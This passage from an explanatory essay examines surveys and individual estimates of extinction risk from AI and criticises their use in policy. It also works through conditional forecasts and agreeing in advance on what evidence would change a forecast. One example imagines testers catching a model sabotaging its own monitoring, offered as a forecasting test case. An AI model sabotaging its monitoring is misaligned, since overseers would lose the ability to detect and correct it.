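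AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 responses. The median probability had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

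The question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so a high answer need not mean that extinction is likely. It also sets no time limit. Small changes in wording can have large effects. In the same survey, respondents forecast an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance that every occupation could be automated only by 2098.

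The low response rate is another problem. The share answering 10% or more would fall from 51% to about 5% of those invited if none of the researchers who ignored the invitation would have given that answer, and rise to about 95% if all of them would have, though neither extreme is likely. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for response bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but worried researchers in every group may still have been more likely to reply. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

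Self-selection can matter a lot. Before a public event at Harvard on the subject, attendees gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question.

Two newer surveys asked about lesser disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. For 18 of 24 types of AI risk, they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10% if nothing changed. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. The threshold for a catastrophe was about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so the answers have little bearing on extinction.

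The other is a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reported in November that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten saw at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Even if the 103 were a random sample, each percentage would have a margin of error of up to ten points. News coverage describes the participants but apparently not how many people Cybernews invited,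 so readers cannot judge how far the sample was from random. "Catastrophe" and "major risk" also cover much more than extinction.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. Their agreement with the human median is almost no evidence about the true risk, because the models were trained on text that includes the published surveys. They would probably answer 10% whether the true risk was 1% or 50%.

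### Individual estimates

Most of the figures reported in the news come from people who work on AI safety. The table combines Hubinger's estimate with others from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

| Person | Chance of extinction | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
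| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Ten years | None stated |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None stated | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None stated | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Reportedly 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

Williams's figure implies a hazard of about 40% a year, nearly 40 times Hubinger's lower bound. But someone sure that governments would step in could accept Williams's figure and still expect humanity to survive. Irving's 50% can't be converted into a yearly hazard.

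Nanda and Irving both appear in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that warns about AI. The interviewees are not a representative sample. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are over-represented. They may still be right, and safety team members may know more than most researchers about how current models misbehave, but people who already thought AI dangerous were also more likely to choose safety work.

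The number 10% appears suspiciously often. Axios suggests that people inside an AI company can use it as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If so, Hubinger, Nanda and the median researcher may agree only because people choose 10% when they think a risk is serious but don't know how large it is.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore these probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, none of which works for extinction by AI.

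Past cases can support a probability, as accident records do for car insurance, but no past case resembles an existential catastrophe caused by AI. A theory can also support one, as physics does for asteroid impacts, but we have no comparable theory of how people will develop and govern AI. The remaining option is to trust forecasters who have been right before, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to this for a less obvious reason.

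A forecaster who knew the true probability of every event but never reported less than 1% would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Her scores would barely suffer, because small risks make up few of her forecasts and scoring rules only slightly penalize a small exaggeration in percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that under one standard scoring rule, it would take roughly 100 million forecasts to show that she is worse than someone who always reports the true probability, and under another, about a trillion. But someone who reports 0% for an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score under the first rule. A forecaster who is unsure therefore has a reason to guess high.

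They add that a government owes people reasons when it restricts what they can do, for example by banning the release of AI models that anyone can download and modify. In their view, a guess that reasonable people can reject isn't a good enough reason, so governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, rather than restrict AI development.

The sharpest reply to this last step came from Aryeh Englander, in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter where it appeared. Englander agreed that the forecasts are unreliable but wrote that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, so policies should also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable rule for most laws, but it is a judgement about fairness and doesn't reduce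 the risk.

Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities let people hold forecasters accountable for their predictions about AI progress, and that they complement scenarios and other tools. This is convincing for questions that get answered within a few years, as Narayanan and Kapoor also accept. It doesn't answer their objection about extinction, where the tournament found no link between accuracy and views on risk. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but that policymakers can ask experts to express their uncertainty in ways other than a probability.

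How much the unreliability matters depends on the policy. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, which Stix and colleagues priced at $550 trillion. It is worth paying for if the risk is above

$10 billion / (0.1 × $550 trillion) = 0.018%

The superforecasters' 0.38% is twenty times that, so they and the experts can disagree about the risk and still agree to buy the safeguard. If a long pause in AI development cost $10 trillion and halved the risk, the break-even point would be 3.6%, which lies between the tournament experts' 3% and the latest survey's 10%. The decision to pause would then depend on which estimate is right, and nobody can show that.

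Another comment on the essay points out that a forecast of extinction by AI depends on what people will do to prevent it, and this problem applies to every figure so far. If everyone expects good safety work, the forecast will be low, but that doesn't make the work unnecessary. To separate the danger from the response, forecasters have to say what safety work they are assuming.

### Agreeing in advance on what would change a forecast

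A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. The Forecasting Research Institute now collects such forecasts from a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026 about an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The conditions include a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

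| Chance of such a catastrophe, median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Conditional forecasts can show what two people disagree about. Suppose that both accept the last column and that these are the only two scenarios. One person gives rapid progress a 10% chance and gets a total risk of 2.8%, while the other gives it a 90% chance and gets 9.2%. They agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be, so most of their disagreement will disappear by 2030, when they can see which kind exists.

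People who disagree about the danger can choose another event to watch, one whose outcome should be known within a few years. They can write down beforehand how probable they think the event is, and what they would believe about the danger if it did or didn't happen. For example, they might consider whether, by the end of 2030, independent testers will catch a model in ordinary use sabotaging its own monitoring when this doesn't help it finish a task. The answers below are invented.

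| | Sceptic | Worried person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction by 2100, today | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that the event happens by 2030 | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of extinction if the event happens | 5.5% | 30% |
| Chance of extinction if it doesn't | 0.5% | 10% |

In each column, today's estimate must equal the average of the last two estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome. For the worried person, 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%. Anyone who says the event would raise their estimate must therefore accept that its absence would lower it. People often break this rule by treating both AI accidents and quiet years as evidence of danger, or both as evidence of safety.

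The event is also a small test of the two people. The worried person considers it five times as probable as the sceptic does, so if it happens, onlookers have some reason to trust the worried person more. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptic by a factor of 1.8, but the two would then be at 0.5% and 10%, still twenty times apart. Real forecasters seem to disagree in a similar way. Narayanan and Kapoor report that in a follow-up to the tournament, many of the disagreements came from basic differences in worldview that went beyond AI. No single event by 2030 is likely to settle those differences, though a list of events, one for each step from capability to failed recovery, would at least show which steps people disagree about.

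The wording of each event has to be exact. The panel's forecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two newest models. This didn't count, because the models were already out. Forecasts can also be misreported. According to a reader's comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid, then reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected this after criticism.

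The same event could reasonably lead some people to raise their estimate of extinction risk and others to lower it. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. One forecaster might see the event as a sign that AI is dangerous and raise their estimate. Another might lower it, as some on the panel would, because they expect a serious warning to bring in protective rules before anything worse happens. Both can be consistent, but each has to choose before the event which way it would change their estimate.
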